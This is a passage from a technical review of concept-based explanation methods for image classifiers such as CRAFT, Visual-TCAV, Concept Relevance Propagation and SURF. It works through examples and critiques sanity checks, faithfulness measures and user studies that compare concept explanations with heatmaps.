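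Suppose a layer has two cells. The left cell shows a blade and has activations (4, 0, 2), and the right one shows an engine and has (0, 2, 2). Their average is (2, 1, 2), so each concept has a coefficient of 1. To map the blade coefficient, Grad-CAM takes the dot product of each cell's activations with $d_1 = (4, -1, 1)/9$ and divides by the number of cells. The left cell gets 1 and the right cell 0. A map of the plain dot product with the blade's direction would give 5 and 1, so the engine would appear faintly on the blade's map only because both objects raise the third activation.

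The two values, 1 and 0, add up to the blade's coefficient. The values in any such map add up to the concept's coefficient if CRAFT cuts ResNet-50 after the averaging step, Grad-CAM uses the last feature maps, and the values are added before Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A concept with a coefficient of 0 gets a blank map (except at a kink), even if a person can see a trace of it in the photograph.

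Black-box methods don't need any of this calculus. For occlusion, one covers a region $R$, runs the network up to the chosen layer, and solves for the coefficients again with the same bank:

$$O_k(R) = u_k(x) - u_k(x_{\setminus R})$$

Each solution contains the coefficients for all 25 concepts, so one run per position of the grey square produces all 25 maps. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each concept, but it doesn't have to be rerun for each position.

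### Detecting a concept and using it

The formula for $u_k$ does not include the class, so a concept attribution map shows where the network detected a concept, which may not be the region that influenced its decision.

Suppose the class weights for "chain saw" are (1, 0.5, 1), as before, and those for another class are (1, 1, −1). One unit of engine adds 1.5 to the chain saw logit and 0 to the other, but the engine's map is the same for both classes. The grass around the St Bernard could likewise have a bright map, however little it contributes to the prediction. *CE-FAM* (2025) criticizes Network Dissection and the maps by Lucieri and colleagues for locating concepts without clarifying what each one contributes to the prediction.

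With a linear head, multiplying the map of concept $k$ by $v_c \cdot w_k$ makes the map specific to class $c$, because its cells then add up to the concept's contribution to that class's logit. The engine's map stays bright for "chain saw" and goes blank for the other class. A deeper head requires a separate importance score, such as CRAFT's Sobol index, which isn't tied to a location in the image. The decision may also depend on something missing from the concept bank, which no concept map will show.

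### Visual-TCAV: maps for concepts the user chose

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, produce a map of detection and a separate estimate of the contribution to a class. The user supplies example images, as in TCAV, and the CAV is the simple difference of averages. The method then averages the CAV's weights over all positions, which leaves one weight $\bar w_{k,m}$ per feature map. This avoids the problem of a CAV that represents only "stripes on the left". The map is a weighted sum of the feature maps:

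$$M_{k,ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \bar w_{k,m} A_{m,ij}\Big)$$

De Santis and colleagues rescale the map so that it can be compared across photographs. A value of 0 matches a typical high value in the random images, and 1 matches a typical high value in the concept images.

For the contribution, they apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, with a baseline in which every activation is zero:

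$$\mathrm{IG}^c_{m,ij} = A_{m,ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{m,ij}}\, d\alpha$$

As with pixels, these values add up to the change in the logit from the baseline. The method keeps only the positive ones and rescales them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rose the most, and to proportionally less for other classes. It then counts each value to the extent that its feature map matches the concept and its cell is bright on the concept's map:

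$$\text{contribution} = \sum_{i,j} \hat M_{k,ij} \sum_m \hat w_{k,m}\, \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}^c_{m,ij}$$

The hats mark the rescaled quantities, and $\hat w_{k,m}$ leaves out negative weights. Two concepts in the same place, such as the dimples and the round shape of a golf ball, can have similar maps but different contributions.

In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an ox as a dalmatian. De Santis and colleagues report that "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit, but this is a share of the positive evidence only, because the method had already discarded the negative values. The contributions of several concepts also need not sum to a fixed total, since the same activations can count toward two concepts.

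To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a letter in a coloured square ("C" for cucumbers, "T" for taxis and "Z" for zebras) on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They then measured accuracy on images with the wrong letters, which would collapse if a network relied on the letter rather than the object. The contributions the method assigned to the object and the letter largely matched these results, while TCAV often gave both high scores.

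The network trained with letters on every image had learned to classify any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a contribution near zero. But the evidence for "zebra" was the absence of the other two letters, which a map can't highlight.

De Santis and colleagues also compared their explanations with heatmaps, using 60 images and the two networks at the extremes. The judge decided from the explanation whether the object or the letter mattered more. It was right 98.33% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with Integrated Gradients.

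The judge was GPT-5, a language model that can read images, so this isn't evidence about people. For Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 received one explanation for the object and one for the letter, each with its contribution, so it could pick the larger number. For the other methods, it received one heatmap without numbers. It answered "don't know" for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps, and these answers counted as wrong. Without them, Grad-CAM's accuracy would be about 84%. The result is good evidence that Visual-TCAV's numbers were in the right order for these two networks, but weaker evidence that its maps are better than Grad-CAM's.

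### Concept Relevance Propagation: one channel at a time

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the decision instead. Their method, CRP, extends Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the neuron's inputs contribute $z_j$ in total, input $i$ receives

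$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ received from the layers above. At the pixels, these shares form an ordinary heatmap.

CRP treats each channel (feature map) as a concept. To locate one concept, it propagates relevance back from the output to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every other channel there to zero, and continues down to the pixels. Suppose the fur channel receives 4 of a "dog" score of 6 and the eye channel receives the other 2. The fur heatmap then sums to 4 and the eye heatmap to 2, and adding the two gives the ordinary heatmap. Each concept's heatmap shows where in the image its share of the decision came from. To find out what a channel represents, the user looks at the images in which it received the most relevance.

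One of their examples shows the difference between detecting a feature and using it. Four channels in a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons and keys. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance for "remote control", and a channel for keyboard keys received negative relevance. The fourth, channel 446, was also active but received no relevance, though it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". A map of its activations would have marked the buttons on the remote, even though the channel contributed nothing to the decision.

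Using channels as concepts avoids having to learn a concept bank, but a concept may not fit a single channel. Achtibat and colleagues accept that sets of channels generally encode concepts. One channel responded to faint watermarks in photographs of safes, but also to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. A concept can also be highly relevant without being necessary. When they switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but had not been decisive.

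A user study tested five explanation methods, including CRP, with 25 people recruited online for each method. One network had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and another had not. Participants saw explanations of images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Random guessing would be right half of the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
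|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP's advantage in overall accuracy over every other method was statistically significant. Even so, participants who saw CRP wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. CRP was also rated the least clear of the five methods. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. All participants knew in advance which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered the border themselves. It also tested the maps and the example images together, so we can't tell how much the maps helped.

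### What the maps inherit from attribution

An attribution method has the same weaknesses when it explains a concept coefficient instead of a logit. Pixel gradients are just as noisy, because they pass through the same layers. Covering an object with a grey square may change the coefficients for reasons unrelated to the object. Visual-TCAV uses a baseline of zero, so an inactive feature map always contributes nothing, even if its inactivity was informative.

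Maps from late layers are also coarse. In ResNet-50's last stage, each cell stands for a patch 32 pixels wide. A 28 × 28 grid from an earlier layer reduces this to 8 pixels, and De Santis and colleagues' map of church pews was finer in earlier layers. But those layers didn't recognise "car" well, so for some concepts the finer map would come from a layer that doesn't yet detect the concept well.

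More deceptively, a cell's activations depend on a much larger area than the patch it stands for. In ResNet-50's last stage, this receptive field can span the whole image, but software that enlarges the map colours only the cell's own patch. If CRAFT highlights an astronaut's trousers as "ski pants", the pale ground around them may have contributed. One could check by covering the ground and solving for the coefficients again. If the "ski pants" coefficient fell sharply, the trousers alone would not explain the detection.

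Vision transformers make this worse because their attention layers mix information between distant patches. De Santis and colleagues consider concept locations less reliable in these models than in convolutional networks, but they left a systematic test to future work.

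## Whether concept explanations match the model

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody has a correct explanation of a deep network to compare against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They corrupt the network and see whether the explanation changes, or corrupt the explanation and see whether its score gets worse. They also remove the features scored as most important and see whether the output falls.

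### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until no learned weights were left. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until each had memorised over 95% of its training set. A heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change in both cases.

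Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when layers were randomized, but Guided Backpropagation heatmaps stayed mostly the same however many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes a pixel gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives crisp outlines. Even for a network trained on shuffled labels, its heatmaps highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

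Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to show the tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears. The stripes may look sharp in their map mainly because the photograph itself has sharp stripes.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and similarity measures that ignore signs also rated the maps as similar. With signs included, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Part of the outline comes from the choice of baseline, since a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero in any network.

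### Can a good heatmap fail the test?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the images confound the test, which compares heatmaps from trained and untrained networks. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, a correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, so the two heatmaps can be similar even if the method works correctly.

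Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method does depend on the network, at least on some tasks. This evidence consists mostly of example pictures, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on, but here Yona and Greenfeld knew what the right answer looked like. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that the test can do much to separate good methods from bad ones.

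Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. Pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible score, and noisy pixel gradients benefit from the same effect.

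Their other objection is that randomizing only the top layers should leave some of the explanation unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Randomizing a single layer of a ResNet-34 also left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, because skip connections copy activations past that layer.

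Binder and colleagues then covered patches of images with blurred copies and checked how well each heatmap predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the pixel gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. However, Binder and colleagues' argument about lower layers doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same when every layer was random. The randomization test is safest as a warning about maps that stay the same after full randomization without a good reason. Passing it is only weak evidence that a map matches the model, since noise passes too.

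### CRAFT on an untrained network

Fel and colleagues also applied the test to CRAFT. They ran the method on a ResNet-50 with random weights and looked at the three most important concepts for "chain saw". These were mainly groups of crops with similar colours, unlike the blade and engine concepts found in the trained network, so they concluded that CRAFT passes the test.

CRAFT passes the sanity check that compares explanations of a trained and an untrained network, but this is unsurprising. NMF fits the concept bank to the activations, and an untrained network produces different activations. PCA and k-means would probably pass for the same reason. The published comparison also covers only one class and relies on visual inspection.

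Randomizing only the head would be more informative. CRAFT would then select different crops, because it picks images by their predicted class. But if the crops were kept the same, the concept bank would not change, because the factorization does not use the head. A concept's example crops would therefore look just as convincing if the head ignored that concept. With the crops fixed, only the importance scores depend on the head, so they need a separate test.

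### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion and insertion tests were first used to evaluate heatmaps. In a deletion test, one removes pixels in order of importance and records the logit after each step. If the ranking is good, the logit falls quickly. In an insertion test, one starts from a blank input and adds pixels in the same order, and the logit should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

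Fel and colleagues did this with concepts. They set coefficients to zero one after another, rebuilt the activations from the rest and ran the head. In the earlier crop of a chain saw, the blade contributed 3 to the logit and the engine 1.5. Deleting the blade first takes the logit from 4.5 to 1.5 and then to 0. Deleting the engine first takes it from 4.5 to 3 and then to 0. The area under the curve is smaller when the blade is deleted first, so ranking the blade above the engine is better.

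In the comparison described earlier, ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than ranking them by TCAV score. Fel and colleagues repeated both tests with five random seeds.

The curves test only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same curve as 0.51 and 0.49, although a reader would draw different conclusions from them. The results also depend on which output is measured. Bhusal and colleagues track accuracy instead of the logit and measure the area above the deletion curve. If such a curve starts from rebuilt activations, a concept bank that rebuilds them badly may start with low accuracy and so get a better deletion score. Insertion should reveal the problem, because accuracy never recovers fully. Deletion and insertion remain common. *ConEx* (2026), which introduces a method for discovering concepts with the help of a vision-language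 model, uses both to measure faithfulness.

### Does zero remove a concept?

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons, both of which critics had already raised about heatmaps. The first is that setting a coefficient to zero may not remove exactly one concept. For example, a crop with activations (6, 3, 6) contains one unit of each of the two mixtures of blade and engine, (4, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3), which is equivalent to three units each of blade and engine. Deleting the first mixture leaves one unit of blade and two of engine. The test has removed most of the blade and some of the engine, so its result doesn't describe either concept on its own.

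The second reason is that the edited activations may be unrealistic, and CRAFT's random masks have the same problem. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on a feature it shouldn't have used.

This second objection is much weaker at the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, where deleting a concept lowers the logit by exactly its contribution. The problem is serious in earlier layers, but Kumar and Ahuja's proposed alternative doesn't work there.

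Another way to avoid zeros is to use coefficients from a different image, as *Why Fake?* (2026) does to test explanations of deepfake detectors. It splits a source image's activations into concepts and a remainder, then replaces the concept coefficients with those of a target image. If the concepts determine the decision, the detector should now give the same answer as it does for the target. It did so 87.34% of the time, but if its only answers are "real" and "fake", many of these matches would occur by chance. Although the new coefficients come from an actual image, combining them with another image's remainder may still produce unusual activations.

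### Predicting the output from the explanation

In their paper, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness without removing anything. They use a surrogate, a formula that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the surrogate's output $\hat f(x)$ is close to the network's output $f(x)$, averaged over the inputs:

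$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two outputs. By itself this definition is too permissive, because it allows any surrogate, just as the completeness score allows any map. Kumar and Ahuja therefore set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction.
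- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, since an error in a part it ignores can't affect the result.
- The distance should cover all the classes, not only the correct or predicted one.

They argue that the completeness score and ICE's measure, which runs the head on rebuilt activations, fail all three. Their own measure, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), just multiplies each concept coefficient by its importance score and adds up the results:

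$$\hat f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} I_{c,k}\, u_{c,k}(x)$$

$I_{c,k}$ is the importance of concept $k$ for class $c$, and $u_{c,k}(x)$ is its coefficient in the image. They report two errors, averaged over the test images:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \big|f_c(x) - \hat f_c(x)\big|, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c|$$

The logit error is the average error in the logits over all $C$ classes. The probability error is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the surrogate's prediction match the network's, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because the logit error gives the predicted class no special weight, while the probability error depends mostly on that class.

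### Random concepts as a control

A measure of faithfulness should give worse scores to worse explanations. Kumar and Ahuja tested this with a ResNet-50 they had adapted to Caltech-101, a set of photographs from 101 categories. They compared three artificial explanations, each with one concept per class. The "perfect" explanation used the direction of the class's weight vector in the head as the concept, and the vector's length as the concept's importance. The second used the same directions with random importances, and the third used random directions as well.

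The table shows how often each measure's surrogate chose the same class as the network.

| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-style learned map | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The completeness-style measure gave a nonsense explanation a better score than the perfect one. ICE's measure detected random directions, but its score didn't change when the importances were random. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that only SURF passes these tests.

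The 9.0% in the first row can't be the completeness score as defined, because the definition uses the best possible map, and an exact map almost certainly exists here. In this experiment, the map receives a class's single coefficient, $u_c$, and must return activations from which the head can calculate that class's logit. Let $z$ be a list of 2,048 numbers with $v_c \cdot z = \|v_c\|$ for all 101 classes. With 101 equations and 2,048 unknowns, such a list exists as long as the class weights are linearly independent. The map $\psi(u_c) = u_c z$ then reproduces every logit, but training didn't find it or anything close to it. The experiment also differs from the original score in its input, since the original map receives all the concepts together.

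The test shows that a learned map makes the measure unreliable in practice, because the result depends on how well the training went. The surrogate for random concepts is also a good argument for the third requirement, since it picked the right class 97.6% of the time but its logits were wrong by 168 on average.

ICE's measure was designed to test whether a concept bank preserves predictions, so it need not change when the importance scores do. One could report it alongside a separate test of those scores.

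SURF had an advantage in this comparison. The perfect explanation consists of the head's own weights, and SURF uses the formula of a linear head, so it was guaranteed to give that explanation an error of zero. The probability error was also nearly the same for the two corrupted explanations, at 0.862 for random importances and 0.883 for complete nonsense. The perfect explanation would also be useless to a person, because it only restates the class.

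### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods, not including ACE, with five concepts per class. The seven include CDISCO, which finds directions with the singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that works on image segments. The last row repeats the random explanation from the control experiment, which used the same network and dataset but only one concept per class.

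| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

By these numbers, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP are about as unfaithful as random directions. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaces a fifth of the probability. It also had the lowest errors on VGG11 and Inception-v3, but its probability error on VGG11 was still 0.567. For a network that estimates age from face photographs, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

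The paper gives two reasons. First, most of the methods learn a separate concept bank for each class, using only images of that class, so the "chain saw" bank fits badly when SURF applies it to photographs of everything else. Second, most methods lack a condition that would make the concepts' contributions add up to the logit.

The first reason depends partly on what the explanation is for. CRAFT is meant to explain why a network calls something a chain saw, not why it gives a photograph of a dog a chain saw logit of −2. If the surrogate gets the dog's chain saw logit wrong, that matters little to a user who only wants to know why the network calls something a chain saw. But a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs the logits for both classes.

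ConceptSHAP also performed poorly in this setup. Yeh and colleagues trained a set of concepts that together preserve the classifier's accuracy, but for the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja learned 100 shared concepts and kept only the five with the largest scores for each class. They expect learning more concepts to improve the result.

### Importance scores are not weights

SURF uses every importance score as a weight in a sum, but several of these scores were not designed as weights. In the crop with one unit of blade and one of engine, the total Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2, so SURF's sum is 1, while the logit is 4.5. SURF counts the difference of 3.5 as unfaithfulness, even though the indices are correct as shares of variance. ICE has a similar problem because the benchmark used TCAV scores, which are shares of images, as ICE's importance scores.

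Unless the software fixes the length of the directions, CRAFT's measured error depends partly on that arbitrary length. Doubling every direction and halving every coefficient in NMF leaves their product, and therefore the rebuilt activations, unchanged. The example crops and Sobol indices also stay the same, so the explanation hasn't changed, but SURF's sum falls from 1 to 0.5.

CRAFT's numbers in the table fit this account. A surrogate whose logits are all close to zero spreads its probability almost evenly over the 101 classes, so its probability error would be about 0.88 if the network typically gives its top class a probability of 0.89. CRAFT's error was 0.878, but it still chose the right class 90.6% of the time, as expected from weights that are roughly in the right order but far too small. Kumar and Ahuja also found that CRAFT hardly improved, or even got worse, with more concepts.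 With a linear head, Sobol indices add up to 1 however many concepts there are.

The result was similar on a second task, in which the network marked attributes of faces as present or absent. Guessing would be right half the time, but CRAFT's surrogate reached only 19.6%. Neither CRAFT's coefficients nor its Sobol indices can be negative, so their weighted sum can't be either. Such a surrogate will tend to mark every attribute as present, which is usually wrong if most faces lack most attributes.

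MCD, by contrast, got its importances from the head's weights, as $v_c \cdot w_k$, which are the right weights for a linear head. One could calculate the same numbers for CRAFT and ICE with almost no extra computation. For the crop above they are 3 and 1.5, and the sum is 4.5 regardless of the length of the directions. Rerunning the benchmark with these importances would separate errors in the concept banks from errors caused by using a score as a weight. Until then, the low ranking of CRAFT and ICE is weak evidence against their concepts.

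Kumar and Ahuja have a reasonable reply, which is that people see the importance scores next to the concepts and may well read them as weights. If so, the benchmark shows how much that reading would mislead them. Displaying contributions to the logit instead of Sobol indices would fix the problem.

Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF also works only at the final linear layer. At earlier layers, a weighted sum of concepts can't in general reproduce what the remaining layers do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues don't need a surrogate at any layer, because their concept bank is part of the network. Kumar and Ahuja object that networks with built-in explanations often perform worse than ordinary ones, though Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report competitive accuracy on ImageNet.

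Averages over a whole bank can also hide large differences between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) changes the image regions relevant to a concept and measures how closely the concept's response follows. It tested one system based on image segmentation and another based on a vision-language model. Neither was consistently more faithful, and the results depended strongly on the concept. This method checks the link from the image to the concept, while deletion and SURF check the link from the concept to the output, so a concept can pass one check and fail the other.

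## Whether concepts help people more than heatmaps do

An explanation can match a network closely and still not help the person reading it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to show it to people and then ask them questions about the network that have right answers.

### Photographs with captions

Kim and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew roughly what each network relied on. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, then trained four networks on captions of different reliability. The noise level was the percentage of photographs in which a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption, and the levels included 0%, 30% and 100%. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they tested each one on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it could classify images from the picture alone.

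They then trained one CAV for the picture and another for the caption, using captions surrounded by shuffled pixels for the latter. The TCAV scores were consistent with the accuracy results. For taxis, all four networks did well on images without captions, and the picture scored higher than the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions were more accurate on images without captions, and their scores for the picture were also higher.

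Accuracy without captions only approximates the ground truth, because a network that recognises taxis well without a caption might still rely on the caption when it conflicts with the image. Photographs of taxis captioned "cucumber" would have tested this directly.

Kim and colleagues next asked whether people could get the same information from heatmaps. They recruited 50 online workers and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, an averaged pixel gradient. For each class and type of heatmap, a worker saw four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were.

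The heatmaps led workers to the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For taxis at 0% noise, workers wrongly thought the caption mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of heatmap pointed to the correct cue, the other did not.

This is a poor result for those two heatmap methods, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, because no group of workers saw TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues compared the scores directly with the ground truth. Someone who saw 0.9 for the picture and 0.3 for the caption would presumably pick the picture, but you could also reduce a heatmap to two numbers by adding up its values inside and outside the caption. Workers had to estimate those sums by eye from four photographs, and then draw a conclusion about the whole network. The experiment therefore doesn't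 separate the benefit of concepts from the benefit of having a single number. It also left out Grad-CAM, the most useful heatmap in a later study of a similar problem.

### Predicting the network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed a test that works for any kind of explanation. Participants study some images along with the network's answers and explanations. They then see new images without explanations and guess what the network will answer. If the explanations taught them a rule the network follows, they should be able to apply it. The utility score compares them with people who studied the same images and answers without any explanation:

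$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}$$

A score of 1.2 means the explanations made people 20% more accurate, in relative terms. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because they can reveal the network's answer. A heatmap that encoded that answer in its colours would let people score perfectly without learning anything about how the network works.

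Each participant went through three rounds, with five examples to study and seven new images to predict in each. Colin and colleagues used three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The network told two plant families apart by fine details such as veins or leaf edges. The overall shape of the leaf was no help, and the participants weren't botanists.
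- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet-50 often confused these two ImageNet classes, and participants had to work out when it went wrong.

In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who always named the correct animal would predict only half of the network's answers. About 240 people per task passed the screening, roughly 30 for each type of explanation. As a control, one group saw a heatmap that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the network.

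Fel and colleagues later ran the same test with ACE and CRAFT. One CRAFT group saw only the crops that illustrate each concept, and another also saw the concept attribution maps. The table combines the results of both papers.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Pixel gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
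| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people most on the first task, by a wide margin. People who had studied its explanations predicted 94% of the network's answers, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM and 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT effectively tied with the best heatmaps, scoring only about one percentage point higher than SmoothGrad. With 30 people per group and 21 answers each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of one or two points, and more if some people are better at the task than others. For foxes, no explanation helped, and people who saw CRAFT's did worse than those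 who saw none.

The comparison is imperfect because Fel and colleagues reused Colin and colleagues' published figures for the heatmaps, the control and the group without explanations instead of recruiting new groups. Colin and colleagues designed the benchmark to allow this, but online workers recruited in different years may differ. The two papers also share several authors, so people who built the benchmark were testing their own method on it.

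ACE scored below Grad-CAM on all three tasks, so an explanation doesn't become more useful just by being based on concepts.

### What the maps add to the concepts

In the husky task, seeing CRAFT's concepts alone raised people's accuracy by 23 percentage points over no explanation, compared with 21 for Grad-CAM's heatmaps, a difference too small to mean much. People who saw both concepts and concept attribution maps gained 33 points.

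In this task, showing people what the network had detected helped about as much as showing them where to look, and showing them both helped more than either alone. This is good evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation, but hardly any evidence that concepts alone help more than heatmaps alone.

Fel and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that the maps have to be specific to a concept, because no group saw CRAFT's crops next to an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap. If such a group had also predicted 94% of the answers, users could skip the calculation that turns a concept coefficient into a map.

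In the other two tasks, the maps barely changed accuracy, which rose from 84.6% to 86.1% for leaves and fell from 52.8% to 52.2% for foxes.

### Why the task matters so much

The husky task suits any explanation that draws attention to the background. Snow is easy to name, and once people notice that the network responds to it, they can quickly apply the rule to a new photograph. The black border in Achtibat and colleagues' study was a similar cue, and there too people did better with concept explanations than with Grad-CAM.

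The leaf task is different because novices have no names for patterns of veins. They may not need names if a heatmap draws their attention to the edge of a leaf and they can see the difference for themselves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best heatmap depends on the size of the cue. The pixel gradient breaks up a large patch of snow into scattered dots, but it can pick out a thin vein. Grad-CAM's coarse map covers the snow well but blurs the vein. This would explain why the pixel gradient was among the least useful heatmaps for huskies and among the best for leaves.

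There was also less room for improvement with leaves. People without explanations already predicted 75% of the network's answers, so even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies. CRAFT's scores of 1.15 for leaves and 1.53 for huskies are therefore closer than they look, though CRAFT still came much nearer the limit for huskies.

Colin and colleagues proposed that heatmaps fail on the fox task because they show where an important feature is but not what it is. A heatmap can highlight the ears, for example, without showing whether their size, shape or colour matters. They tested this idea with software that estimates how similar two images look to a person, comparing the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were. But there were only three tasks, which differed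 in many other ways, so the correlation is weak evidence for this explanation.

CRAFT was designed to supply the missing "what", so its fox result is hard to explain with this theory. The theory could still hold if CRAFT supplies the "what" only in part. You can see from a set of crops of fox ears that ears matter, but you still have to work out which property of the ears the network uses. Alternatively, the network's mistakes may have many different causes, so that no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples would predict them. Finer concepts might solve the first problem, but if the second explanation is right, they would only add more rules.

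In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes that heatmaps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. That seems a little harsh given the leaf results, where the pixel gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did significantly better than no explanation.

### Faithful heatmaps and useful ones

Colin and colleagues also checked whether more faithful heatmaps are more useful, measuring faithfulness with a pixel deletion test. The relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. In the husky and leaf tasks, where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure.

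Faithfulness still matters, because an unfaithful explanation can teach people a rule that the network doesn't follow. But an explanation can score well on a deletion test by highlighting scattered important pixels that no person could make sense of. The comparison covered only six heatmap methods, and none of these studies repeated it for concepts. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat CRAFT's steeper deletion curves as evidence that people will find CRAFT more helpful.

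### A rerun with a different result

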